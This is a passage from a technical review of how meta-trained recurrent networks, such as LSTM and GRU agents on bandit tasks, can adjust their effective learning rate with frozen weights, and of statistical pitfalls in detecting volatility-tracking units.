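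Wang and colleagues linked volatility to the reliability of the better arm for two reasons. The link matched the human task, in which the better arm was also slightly more reliable in the volatile half, and it increased the reward for adjusting the learning rate. They also trained agents on the original Behrens model, which has no such link, and reported qualitatively similar results without showing the data. The 2016 episodes, as described, differed only in how often the arms jumped, so that experiment better isolates the effect of volatility. Volatility and noise can also interact. Pulcu and Browning found that volatility clearly raised people's learning rates when noise was low, but not when it was high.

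An agent that learns when swaps will come can switch before any prediction error, which would look like very fast learning in a delta-rule fit. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* describes a bandit whose arms swapped at the start of every 100-trial episode. One trained network chose the better arm on 99.8% of trials. A player who waits for a loss before switching makes at least one mistake per swap and can't do better than 99%, so this network must have anticipated some of the swaps. The 2018 training rules out this artefact because swaps were equally likely on every volatile trial. The agent had no timetable to learn, and its training didn't prepare it for the regular 25-trial schedule of the test.

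### Inferring a reversal

A learner can switch arms quickly without a high learning rate in any ordinary sense. Suppose it knows that the left arm pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and that the arms have a 4% chance of swapping on each trial. It only has to work out which of the two situations it is in. The table compares its estimate with that of a delta-rule learner with α = 0.2, starting from the same point after a long run of wins:

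| Losses in a row | Estimate, reversal inference | Change | Estimate, delta rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | | 0.77 | |
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.18 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.31 | −0.08 |

Both learners come to prefer the right arm after the second loss, so they could easily look alike if only the preferred arm is recorded. But the delta rule shifts most after the first loss, when the error is largest, while the other learner shifts most after the second, when it is most uncertain about which situation it is in.

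This learner's effective learning rate is 0.10 after a long run of wins and 0.36 when its estimate is near 0.5. Like the change-point learner with a fixed hazard rate, it will therefore tend to get a higher fitted α in a volatile block, even though it doesn't estimate volatility. Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 control would detect this, because both used delta-rule learners.

We can tell the two apart by measuring how far a preference moves after each outcome, given how strong it was beforehand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, did this for a meta-RL agent on the two-stage task, in which each action usually leads to a particular one of two states, and the states' reward probabilities occasionally swap. Earlier work had used summary statistics, such as how often the agent repeated a choice after a reward, and had taken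 them as evidence of model-based reinforcement learning, which uses knowledge of how actions lead to states to update the actions' values. When Ji-An and colleagues plotted the changes in preference directly, the agent looked much more like a Bayesian learner with a single variable, its belief about which state was currently better.

The match was not exact. The same preference could lead to slightly different moves, depending on earlier inputs. Agents that had not finished training differed substantially from every known model, so an experimenter's results may depend partly on when training stopped.

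Ji-An and colleagues' result makes reversal inference a serious candidate for how the 2016 and 2018 agents worked, since those agents had the same kind of training on a task with similar reversals. It doesn't show that they worked this way, because the study did not compare calm and volatile episodes. Ji-An and colleagues also fitted a network with a single recurrent unit to a monkey's choices in a reversal task, and found that the network's learning rate seemed to depend on the strength of its current preference. If an agent's learning rate depends on preference strength too, its average will change whenever the environment changes how strong the agent's preferences usually are.

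Such questions should be easier to answer with networks smaller than an LSTM. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) takes this approach with Wang and colleagues' mirrored bandits, arguing that the LSTM's complex mechanisms make it hard to interpret.

### Repeating earlier choices

Some learners tend to repeat a choice whether or not it was rewarded, which psychologists call perseveration. After a reversal, these learners stay longer with the arm that used to be better, so fitting a model that doesn't include perseveration will underestimate their learning rate.

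Suppose a learner has α = 0.3 and β = 5, and its estimate for the left arm is 0.8. Two losses in a row bring the estimate down to 0.39, and the softmax then gives left a probability of 0.25. If the learner also has a habit that raises the log-odds of repeating its last choice by 1, that probability rises to 0.48. A delta rule with the same β but no habit would need an α of about 0.22 to produce the same probability. If the habit disappeared in volatile blocks, the fitted learning rate would rise from 0.22 to 0.30 with no change in how the learner responds to outcomes.

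Meta-RL agents tend to repeat their choices. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 network designs on a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs. The best was an LSTM with computation noise, which is random noise added to each recurrent unit's activity at every update. Thirty trained copies of this network lost about as much reward to inferior choices as 31 men who had played the same 300 trials. But the networks switched arms on only 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for the men.

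Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models to the networks' and the men's choices. The model that best fitted the networks' choices combined a Kalman filter with a tendency to repeat choices from several trials back. The estimated bonus for an arm that a network had been choosing was equivalent to up to 16.6 points of expected payoff, compared with 9.7 for the men. Unlike the networks, the men also favoured arms they were unsure about.

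In these fits, a Kalman filter described the networks better than a delta rule with a constant α, which supports a variable learning rate. However, the filter's learning rate varies with how long an arm has gone unchosen, not with volatility. With the settings Tuzsus and colleagues used, it settles near 0.38 for an arm chosen on every trial and climbs towards 0.88 for an arm left unchosen for a long time, because that arm's payoff may have drifted far in the meantime. An agent that switched more often in volatile episodes would return to long-unchosen arms more often, and its average learning rate would rise for that reason alone. The mirrored arms in the 2016 and 2018 experiments avoid this complication because every outcome is informative about both arms.

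In simulations, Tuzsus and colleagues could recover most parameters well, but not the one that sets how far back the repetition habit reaches. The correlation between true and fitted values for that parameter was only 0.49. The best model also predicted more switching than the networks showed, so it left some of their persistence unexplained.

### Changes in choice randomness

An agent can also respond to volatility by following its estimates more or less consistently, which changes β instead of the learning rate α. The two changes are easy to confuse because an outcome shifts the log-odds of choosing left by 2αβ(r − v), so its effect on the next choice depends on α and β only through their product.

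For example, suppose a learner with α = 0.2 and β = 10 starts from an estimate of 0.5 and wins once on the left arm. Its estimate rises to 0.6, and the log-odds of choosing left become 2. A fit that assumed β = 5 would need an estimate of 0.7 to match those log-odds, giving an α of 0.4. With β fixed in the fit, an agent that doubled its β in volatile blocks would therefore appear to have doubled its learning rate.

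The influence of older outcomes can distinguish α from β. With α = 0.2, an outcome keeps 33% of its original weight after five more trials, whereas with α = 0.4 it keeps only 8%. A fit in which β is free can use this difference if there are enough choices to measure such small influences. The 2016 analysis estimated β separately for every block, which largely prevents changes in β from being mistaken for changes in α. For the 2018 analysis, Wang and colleagues describe the learning rule and the sliding window but not the choice rule, so it is unclear how much a change in β could have affected the estimate of α.

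The risk also arises in practice, because learners can cope with volatility without raising their fitted learning rate. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* reports that human participants had a lower learning rate in a volatile environment than in a stable one, although the optimal learner for the task would have raised it. An experimenter who looked only at α would have concluded that these people adapted in the wrong direction. According to the study, as its title suggests, randomness in choice was important to good performance.

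The most direct remedy is to extend the control that Wang and colleagues already used. They simulated a learner with a fixed learning rate and showed that their method estimated a fixed rate. The same test could use learners that infer reversals with a constant swap probability, repeat their choices less in volatile blocks, or change only their β. If the estimated α rose for any of these learners, the experimenter would know how large a rise that behaviour could produce and could compare it with the rise in the trained agent.

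## How fixed weights can give a variable learning rate

Fitting a learning model to an agent's choices gives an estimate of the agent's learning rate over many trials. Anyone with a copy of the network can also calculate how far a single outcome would move the network's estimate, because with its weights frozen, the network is a fixed mathematical function. The same calculation shows how the learning rate can change while the weights stay the same.

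### A rate that depends on the whole hidden state

Together, the weights define a function F that turns the current hidden state and the latest input into the next hidden state:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, input)

Suppose the network's estimate v is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities whose weights w are also frozen:

v = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Solving the delta rule for α then gives the effective learning rate for one outcome r:

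effective learning rate = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)/(r − vₜ)

Foucault and Meyniel (2021) used this ratio to follow the learning rate of small prediction networks from one observation to the next.

The new estimate depends on all of hₜ, whereas the current estimate, vₜ, is only one weighted sum of the activities in hₜ. In a network with two units and readout weights of 0.5, activities of 0.8 and 0.8 give the same estimate, 0.8, as activities of 0.7 and 0.9. The same outcome can then change the estimate by different amounts in these two states.

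In a network with a single unit, the estimate fixes the activity, so the learning rate can depend only on the estimate and the outcome. The learning rate can still vary, since the reversal-inference learner of the previous section has only one variable and learns faster when it is undecided. But for a given estimate, a single-unit network cannot respond more strongly to a loss in a volatile episode than to the same loss in a calm one. That requires at least one dimension of activity beyond the estimate. The ideal learner's formula likewise requires two numbers, the mean and the variance. Ji-An and colleagues found that one preference could lead to a range of moves in their meta-RL agent, so its hidden state must have contained something besides the preference.

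The ratio can also vary when nothing has adapted. Suppose the first of the two units follows a delta rule with α = 0.35 and the second one with α = 0.05. When both activities are 0.8, the effective learning rate is 0.20 for a win or a loss. When they are 0.7 and 0.9, as they might be after a recent loss, the rate is 0.28 for a win and 0.18 for a loss, because the lower activity of the fast unit makes it move more after a win and less after a loss.

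A safer way to measure the learning rate is to run the network twice from the same hidden state, once with a win and once with a loss, and subtract the estimate after the loss from the estimate after the win. If both outcomes have the same learning rate α, the difference is α. In the two-unit example the difference is 0.20 from either state, which correctly shows that the network always gives the latest outcome the same weight.

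In a linear network, the gap between the estimates after a win and after a loss is constant. If F(h, r) = Ah + Br, where A and B are fixed weights, the gap is w·B for every h. The network can combine as many timescales as it has units, but it can't give the latest outcome more weight in some states than in others. To adapt its learning rate, a network needs a nonlinearity that lets its state scale the effect of the outcome.

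Researchers could measure the gap in a trained bandit agent by using its log-odds of choosing left in place of v. For a softmax learner the gap would be 2αβ, so it would still combine the learning rate α with the consistency of choice β. But it would show each hidden state's sensitivity without pooling episodes, which Wang and colleagues had to do in 2018.

### A two-variable example

The following learner is a constructed example, not a trained network. It has an estimate v and a running average of surprise, s (a different quantity from the noise variance s in the Kalman filter):

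v becomes v + g(s)(r − v), where g(s) = 0.05 + 0.5s

s becomes s + 0.3((r − v)² − s)

Surprise is the squared prediction error, and both updates use the old values of v and s. The numbers 0.05, 0.5 and 0.3 represent frozen weights. If v is 0.8, a trial without reward lowers it to 0.72 when s is 0.1, but to 0.56 when s is 0.5.

Now suppose that an arm has been paying reliably, so that v = 0.8 and s = 0.1, and then its reward probability drops and it loses six times in a row:

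| Losses in a row | Estimate v | Surprise s | Learning rate for the next outcome | Estimate with α fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The learning rate more than doubles and then starts to fall as losses become less surprising. The estimate drops below 0.5 after three losses, whereas it takes five with the fixed rate.

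This learner makes only the fast adjustment. Its surprise average depends mostly on the last several trials, so a long volatile block would have no lasting effect once the latest burst had faded. A slow adjustment would need another variable that changes by much less than 30% of its error per trial.

It also responds to noise as if it were volatility. Its learning rate settles near 0.10 on an arm with a constant 0.9 probability of reward, and near 0.19 on an arm with a constant 0.5 probability, although neither arm changes and the second arm's outcomes are noisier. It could also use the order of the outcomes by averaging the product of successive errors instead of the squared error, but storing the last error would take a third variable.

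### Gates as learning rates

In the constructed example, s multiplies the prediction error. Gated networks have this kind of multiplication built in. Each of the 48 LSTM units in the DeepMind agent has a memory cell c, and the unit updates it as follows:

input gate: iₜ = sigmoid(W₁hₜ₋₁ + U₁xₜ + b₁)

forget gate: fₜ = sigmoid(W₂hₜ₋₁ + U₂xₜ + b₂)

memory cell: cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(W₃hₜ₋₁ + U₃xₜ + b₃)

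output gate: oₜ = sigmoid(W₄hₜ₋₁ + U₄xₜ + b₄)

output: hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The tanh term in the third line is the new content that the cell may take in. The full hidden state of an LSTM includes both c and h because both carry over to the next step.

Suppose the forget gate stays at 1 − α, the input gate stays at α, and the new content equals the latest reward. The third line becomes

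cₜ = (1 − α)cₜ₋₁ + αrₜ

which is the delta rule again. The cell never calculates a prediction error, but it moves just as if it had.

In a real LSTM, the gates depend on hₜ₋₁, so α can change from trial to trial. If the total input to the input gate is −2.2, the gate's value is 0.1. An extra 1.35 from other units raises it to 0.3, and an equal and opposite change in the input to the forget gate lowers that gate's value from 0.9 to 0.7. Together, these changes triple the cell's learning rate.

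*Transfer Learning for Dead Fuel Moisture Prediction Using Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar change by hand. The method takes an LSTM pretrained on data with one characteristic timescale and adds constants to the biases of its input and forget gates, which speeds the network up or slows it down. This changes the trained parameters, but recurrent activity enters the same sum as the bias, so other units in a frozen network can shift the gates in the same way and later shift them back.

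With changing gates, the weight of a past outcome is no longer α(1 − α)ᵏ. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, expand the cell equation and show that the content from trial j has this weight at trial t:

iⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fₜ

One unusual trial can therefore reduce the weight of everything before it. If α is normally 0.1, everything before the latest outcome makes up 90% of the estimate. A trial with α = 0.5 cuts that share to 50%, which is useful if the arms have just swapped.

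The discount is permanent because forget gates lie between 0 and 1, so the weight on each past outcome can only shrink. An ideal change-point learner that assigns some probability to a reversal after several losses can return to its old estimate if the losses turn out to be bad luck. A single LSTM cell cannot recover information it has erased, though another cell in the network may have kept it.

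An LSTM's forget and input gates do not have to sum to 1. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 and the input gate at 0.3, a long run of rewards brings the cell state towards 3, so the cell state is a fading count of rewards instead of an estimate of their probability. The learning rate then corresponds to two separate properties, how much the latest outcome changes the cell state and how fast older outcomes fade, but a delta-rule fit has only one parameter for both.

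The gated recurrent unit (GRU) removes this freedom by using one gate for both jobs:

hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)nₜ

Here n is the new content and z is the update gate, which is again a sigmoid of the previous activity and the current input. The learning rate is 1 − z. The new content is

nₜ = tanh(Uxₜ + ρₜ(Whₜ₋₁) + b)

where ρ, the reset gate, controls how much the previous activity contributes. With ρ at zero, the new content depends only on the latest input, and the unit behaves like a delta rule with a variable α. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of networks that treat time as continuous, the GRU has fewer gates than the LSTM but essentially keeps its adaptive time constant.

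### What sets the gates

Gates make a variable learning rate possible, but training still has to find weights that open them at the right times. An LSTM gate receives the latest reward as well as the previous activity, so a surprising outcome can raise the learning rate applied to that same outcome. In the constructed example, surprise affects the learning rate only for later outcomes.

However, a single gate cannot detect both kinds of surprise, a loss when the estimate is high and a win when it is low. The gate squashes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of r and v is large in both of those cases and small in the two unsurprising ones. This is the "exclusive or" problem, which a single artificial neuron cannot solve. A network can handle the two kinds of surprise in different cells, or some units can detect surprise and pass that signal to the gates one step later.

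Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, reached the same gated form from a different starting point. They asked what a network would need in order to cope with the same data arriving at different speeds. In continuous time, an ordinary recurrent network follows

dh/dt = tanh(…) − h

If the data arrive at speed α, the right-hand side of the network's continuous-time equation must be multiplied by α. When the equation is converted back to discrete steps, each unit's new activity is 1 − α times its old activity plus α times the newly computed value. If the speed varies, α must be replaced by a gate, g(t), which the network computes from the data. The network's memory at time t then spans roughly 1/g(t) steps.

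Tallec and Ollivier compared 64-unit networks on reproducing the previous character in a random sequence. When they stretched every sequence by repeating each character the same number of times, units with a constant learned α did as well as gated units, and both made practically no errors. This fits the derivation, in which a gate is needed only when the speed varies.

A volatile bandit differs from a calm one played faster because its hidden probabilities change more quickly while the player still gets one noisy outcome per trial. In pure time-warping, where everything happens ten times faster, the learning rate would have to be ten times higher. For a slowly drifting average, a tenfold increase in drift variance would raise the Kalman filter's gain only about threefold, since the gain grows with the square root of that variance. During training on bandits, the gates therefore have to learn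 a different relationship from the one in this derivation.

Levy and colleagues found that an LSTM's performance on some language tasks depends mostly on its gates. On a standard test of predicting the next word, their medium-sized LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9 (lower is better). Removing the recurrent input to the new content lowered it to 80.5, while removing the gates raised it to 140.9. A version whose gates received only the current word still scored 83.3.

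That last result probably doesn't carry over to bandits. A word contains a lot of information about whether it is worth remembering, but a single loss doesn't show whether the episode is calm or volatile. If the gates received only the last action and its reward, each gate would have the same value after every loss on the left arm. The memory of earlier outcomes would have to affect the learning rate less directly.

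### Curvature in networks without gates

An ungated network can also change how strongly it responds to an outcome, but only through its squashing function. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2, so the same small reward signal changes a unit's activation much more when the rest of the unit's input is near zero.

A tanh unit with activity h has a slope of 1 − h², so it responds most strongly to input when h is near 0. If the same unit carries the estimate, the learning rate depends on that estimate. Like the reversal-inference learner, the network then learns fastest when the estimate favors neither option, however volatile the episode is.

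With two units, the learning rate can depend less on the current readout. In another constructed example, one unit has activity tanh(x + d) and the other has tanh(x − d), where x carries the evidence about the arms and d comes from elsewhere in the network. The readout is the average of the two activities. When x = 0, the activities cancel and the readout is 0 for any d. But the readout's slope with respect to x falls from 1 to 0.42 to 0.07 as d goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so d controls the learning rate without a gate.

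This leaves the estimate unchanged only at x = 0. At x = 1, raising d from 0 to 1 also moves the readout from 0.76 to 0.48, so a change in the learning rate would shift the estimate without any new outcome. More units could cancel that shift, and Foucault and Meyniel note that ungated networks with enough units can approximate any such dynamics. When they removed the gates from small trained networks, however, the signal for precision became entangled with the prediction, as a later section describes. Random noise in the units' activity, also covered later, can make the learning rate vary too.

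### The same principle in learned optimizers

Networks that train other networks provide a second case in which the hidden state sets the size of each step. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained GRUs to act as optimizers. An optimizer adjusts the parameters of a problem to reduce an error, using the gradient, which describes how the error changes as each parameter changes. Theirs had this form:

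hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gradient)

change in the parameter = w·hₖ₊₁

An outer loop trained F and w on many problems of one kind, and the weights then stayed fixed while the network solved new ones. The gradient is the closest parallel to the bandit agent's prediction error. But the optimizer receives the gradient as an input and adjusts a parameter outside the network. A bandit agent has to keep its estimate in the hidden state and must itself compare that estimate with the reward.

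The experimenters trained an optimizer for each of four tasks, ranging from fitting random linear regressions to training a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. Each optimizer reached a lower average training error than three standard methods, whose settings the experimenters had chosen from 2,500 random combinations per task.

Researchers held a learned optimizer's hidden state constant, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting change in the parameter. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate in that state. A vertical shift of the curve is momentum, a tendency to keep moving the parameter in the same direction. The slope measures the optimizer's sensitivity to the gradient separately from momentum, just as the difference between a bandit agent's responses to a win and a loss measures its sensitivity to reward separately from any shift common to both.

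They also looked for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. Near a fixed point, the network is approximately linear and behaves like a set of momentum rules, each with its own constant learning rate and timescale. One optimizer for linear regression behaved almost entirely this way, and its main learning rate and timescale matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. The learning rate can change only when the state moves far enough to change the linear approximation.

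In the optimizers for linear regression and digit recognition, the state moved even when the gradient was zero. It started away from the fixed points, and the learning rate rose and then fell as it drifted towards them. The drift stayed in directions that the readout ignores, so it didn't change the parameter by itself. The learning rate therefore followed a schedule that ran regardless of the gradients. A bandit agent could have such a schedule too, and it would look like early learning followed by growing confidence. The two block orders in the 2018 experiment guard against mistaking one for the other.

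Another mechanism did respond to the input. On three of the tasks, holding the gradient at different values produced fixed points along an S-shaped curve. Several large gradients in a row moved the state towards one end of the curve, where the learning rate was lower. This makes sense for an optimizer, because a large gradient can send its next step far off course. In a volatile bandit, the learning rate should rise instead, since repeated errors suggest that the old estimate is out of date. The hidden state can control the learning rate in both cases, but training determines whether the rate goes up or down.

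The digit-recognition optimizer had a line of fixed points when the gradient was zero, and the learning rate differed from one end of the line to the other. Such a line could store a learning rate because the state can stay where recent inputs left it. With only one fixed point, the state eventually returns there and any adjustment fades, much like the burst after a suspected reversal. A bandit agent that remembered the volatility of a whole block would need something similar to the line, or at least a direction in which its activity decayed very slowly.

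Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the line let the optimizer treat different types of parameter differently, but described this evidence as correlational. The slopes are better supported, because they come from running the trained network at chosen states. But the study analysed only the best optimizer for each task, and did not test how much performance would drop if the state could no longer change the slope.

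In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied dynamical analysis to agents that act in an environment. They trained ungated networks, GRUs and a newer recurrent design called Mamba on mazes and video games, keeping the hidden state from one episode of a task to the next. Once an agent had worked out a task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after the experimenters disturbed either the state or the environment. The study did not measure learning rates, but if the hidden state were this stable in every direction, the network would erase a slow volatility estimate along with the disturbances.

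*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) plots the activity of RL² agents next to the belief states of ideal learners, on two-armed bandits with fixed or changing reward probabilities. These plots show how the network's states are arranged, but not how much an outcome would change the estimate from a given state.

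## Which activity carries the adjustment in meta-trained agents

The most direct evidence about individual units comes from the 2018 DeepMind experiment, in which Wang and colleagues found activity that followed the volatility in more than a third of the agent's 48 units. The statistics behind this number are weaker than they look. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the network uses this activity to set its learning rate.

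### Units that follow volatility

Wang and colleagues regressed each unit's activity in each episode on the true volatility, coded as 0 in the calm half and 1 in the volatile half. They also included the previous reward, the next action and the true reward probability in the regression, so that a unit responding only to one of these would not count as following volatility. Leaving these three variables out made little difference.

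A unit passed if its slope for volatility differed from zero at a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of about 0.001, which is 0.05 divided by the number of units tested (48). On average, 37% of units passed (with a standard error of 1 percentage point), or about 18 of the 48. If no units were related to volatility and the test worked as intended, about one unit would pass in every 20 episodes.

Volatility changed in a single step per episode, after trial 100, so anything that differs between the first half and the second will correlate with it. With 200 trials, the step has to explain only about 5% of the variance that the other variables leave over. It explains 75% in a unit whose activity simply rises steadily through the episode.

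Such a unit would seem more active under volatility when the volatile half came second, and less active when it came first. Both cases would add to the 37%, because the count included slopes of either sign. The same 18 units also did not have to pass in every episode. Steady drift is a realistic worry, since activity in the learned optimizers of the previous section drifted even without input.

### Slow activity and false positives

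Activity can also pass the test without a steady trend, as long as it changes slowly. Suppose a unit keeps a running average, with learning rate α, of a random input that has nothing to do with volatility. Each value contains most of the previous one, so successive values have a correlation of 1 − α. The regression still counts 200 trials as 200 separate pieces of evidence, although at α = 0.1 they are worth only about ten. The chance that such a unit passes in a given episode is approximately:

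| Learning rate α of the unit | Correlation between successive values | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% |

At α = 0.1, unrelated units would pass more often than the agent's units did. Most of the 37% may still be genuine, but the percentage alone isn't enough to establish that.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) documented the same problem in research on the striatum, a brain structure involved in learning from reward. Many studies had reported striatal neurons that encode action values, the rewards an animal expects from particular actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and paired them with unrelated simulated learning sessions. The standard regression classed 42% of them as action-value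 neurons, when chance would give just under 10%. Coincidentally, it also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode action values.

Real neurons gave similar results. In recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats, 36% and 23% of neurons, respectively, appeared to encode values from simulated sessions. Longer sessions don't help, because the threshold for significance falls as trials accumulate while the spurious correlations persist. A permutation test does help, because it compares how well a neuron's activity fits the values from its own session with how well it fits values from other sessions. In one set of recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, this test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

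Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with a reanalysis of recordings from eight brain areas in rats. Under several stricter tests, the action-value signals shrank but stayed above chance in most of the areas. They also simulated unrelated neurons whose activity changed as slowly as in their recordings, and an ordinary regression classed just over 10% of these as action-value neurons instead of the expected 5%. The false-positive rate depends on how slowly the activity changes, and in their recordings the correlation between successive trials averaged only about 0.2. An LSTM unit's activity probably changes much more slowly, since the unit keeps its contents by default and has no random spiking.

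Shin and colleagues objected that the permutation test can be too strict when all sessions have a similar block structure, because values from another session then resemble those from the neuron's own session. The 2018 bandit task is an extreme case because it has only two volatility sequences, which are mirror images. Volatility taken from another episode would give a slope of about the same size every time, so hardly any unit could pass. An experimenter would need new test episodes in which volatility switches at random times, which are very easy to generate for a frozen network.

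### Comparing episodes at the same trial

Wang and colleagues also ran the regression across episodes, one trial position at a time. At trial 150, for example, some episodes are in a calm half and others in a volatile half. A steady drift has reached the same point in all of them, so it cannot be mistaken for an effect of volatility. Slow activity isn't a problem either, because the hidden state is reset at the start of each episode, which makes the episodes independent samples.

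This is the better of the two analyses, but it cannot separate volatility from its immediate effects. After a reversal, losses come in longer runs and the agent's preferences are weaker. The activity of a unit that responds to recent surprise, or to how undecided the agent is, would therefore differ between the calm and volatile halves even if the unit did not estimate volatility. The regression includes neither variable.

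Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that such substitutions happen easily. They simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never computed action values. The standard analysis still classed 38% of them as action-value neurons.

The timing of the correlation could help tell these possibilities apart. In the first 25 trials of an episode, before any reversal, the two kinds of episode differ only in how often the better arm gives a reward (80% of the time in one and 75% in the other), so a unit that estimates volatility from outcomes should hardly distinguish them. A unit that retains a memory of the volatility of a whole block should keep signalling volatility for a while after the volatile half has ended. A unit that responds to surprise should respond only for several trials after each reversal.

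### Decoding an ideal learner's estimate

In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues built a Bayesian agent that knew the rules of the training environment and estimated the volatility on every trial. They then fitted a decoder, a regression that predicted this estimate from the activity of all the units together, and applied it to episodes left out of the fit. The main text shows the decoded signal in a sample episode but doesn't give the decoder's accuracy.

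The Bayesian agent's estimate can differ from the block's actual volatility. In the volatile training state, the better arm never lost, so an isolated loss between two wins would require the arms to swap and then immediately swap back, which has a probability of 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). In the calm state, a loss followed by a win has a probability of 0.19 (0.25 × 0.75). Isolated losses are therefore evidence of calm, while several losses in a row are evidence of volatility.

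In the volatile test blocks, the better arm lost about five times by chance in the 25 trials between reversals. If all five losses are isolated, these outcomes are more than 800 times as probable in the calm training state as in the volatile one. An ideal learner with the agent's training would often conclude that the calm state had returned before the next reversal, and its volatility estimate would rise and fall several times within a block the experimenters labelled volatile.

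A decoder that reproduces this estimate may therefore be reading out the fast adjustment after a reversal rather than a slow estimate that lasts for the block. Wang and colleagues noticed that the Bayesian estimate reacted to events on single trials and, early in an episode, reflected the particular outcomes more than the volatility. They used the true volatility in the unit analysis partly for this reason, and report that using the estimate instead gave qualitatively similar results.

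### What an intervention would have to show

A network can contain information that it never uses. The main text and methods of the 2018 paper report no experiment that altered the volatility-related units. They report an intervention on the input of a modified agent, which received its prediction error in place of the reward. The agent chose between a safe arm that paid 1 and a risky arm that sometimes paid 4. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 4 from the prediction error after each win on the risky arm, the agent chose that arm less often. Because the weights were frozen, the false error must have changed the agent's choices through its activity, but the experiment doesn't identify which units determine how strongly an error affects later choices.

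Removing the 18 or so units could test whether they carry the adjustment. Holding each one at its average activity would be better than setting it to zero, which might put the network in a state that never occurs normally. If these units carry the adjustment, the agent should still learn which arm is better but should respond to an outcome equally strongly in calm and volatile blocks. The result must be compared with the effect of removing 18 other units, because losing more than a third of a network is likely to damage it whatever those units do. If removing them had no effect, the result would be ambiguous, since the remaining units might carry the same information.

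Shifting the activity is more informative. The experimenter would push the hidden state towards "volatile" and measure the gap between the preferences after a win and after a loss, as in the previous section. The gap should widen, and a push the other way should narrow it. A push of equal size in a random direction should have little effect. The push towards "volatile" should also leave the preference before the outcome unchanged, because otherwise the gap might change only because the agent has become less decided.

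The decoder's weights may be the wrong direction for this push. Suppose one unit's activity is volatility plus preference, and another's is preference alone. The best decoder for volatility subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's. Pushing the network along those weights would lower the second unit's activity and so change the preference, whereas a real rise in volatility affects only the first unit. A safer direction is the average difference between calm and volatile states in which the agent has the same preference. The next section describes a perturbation of this general kind, which Foucault and Meyniel carried out for precision in small prediction networks.

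### Volatility as part of a belief

These tests are all designed to detect a variable that sets the learning rate, but the network may not have one. It may hold only a belief state about the hidden facts of the task, and the learning rate may result from how it updates that belief.

When a single arm has a fixed but unknown reward probability, and all values are equally likely at first, an ideal learner needs to store only the number of wins and losses. After n outcomes, the next one moves its estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error. The learning rate falls from 0.33 for the first outcome to 0.05 for the twentieth, although the learner only updates its counts.

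It would be just as correct to say that this learner stores an estimate and a learning rate. Three wins and one loss give an estimate of 0.67 and a learning rate of 1/7, and those two numbers determine the counts. Any method that measures only what information the activity contains therefore cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

The 2018 training environment could be calm or volatile, with either the left or the right arm currently better, which gives four main possibilities. A belief over these four includes the probability that the environment is volatile. We would therefore expect some units to correlate with volatility, and a decoder to be able to read it out, whether the network holds a belief state or a learning-rate variable, so the 37% result doesn't favour either.

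### Evidence that hidden states contain beliefs

Another result from the 2018 paper fits the belief account well. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a task in which one of two cues brought a reward, and the rewarded cue sometimes switched. When they plotted the agent's hidden states in two dimensions, the states clustered by which cue was rewarded. After a switch, the activity jumped from one cluster to the other. However, rewards in this task were certain, so a single outcome revealed the switch and the agent did not need degrees of belief.

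The same limitation applies to *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, which compared an ordinary agent with one that received the task's identity as input and had its memory reset between episodes. In its bandit task, one arm always gave a reward and the other never did. Each agent had ten pulls, and each pull counted as an episode. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards, the best possible average. They also performed alike in a second task, where they had to find a goal at one end or the other of a corridor. The ideal learning rate in the bandit is 1 for the first outcome, after which there is nothing left to learn, so the experiment is little help in understanding how a network adjusts its learning rate gradually.

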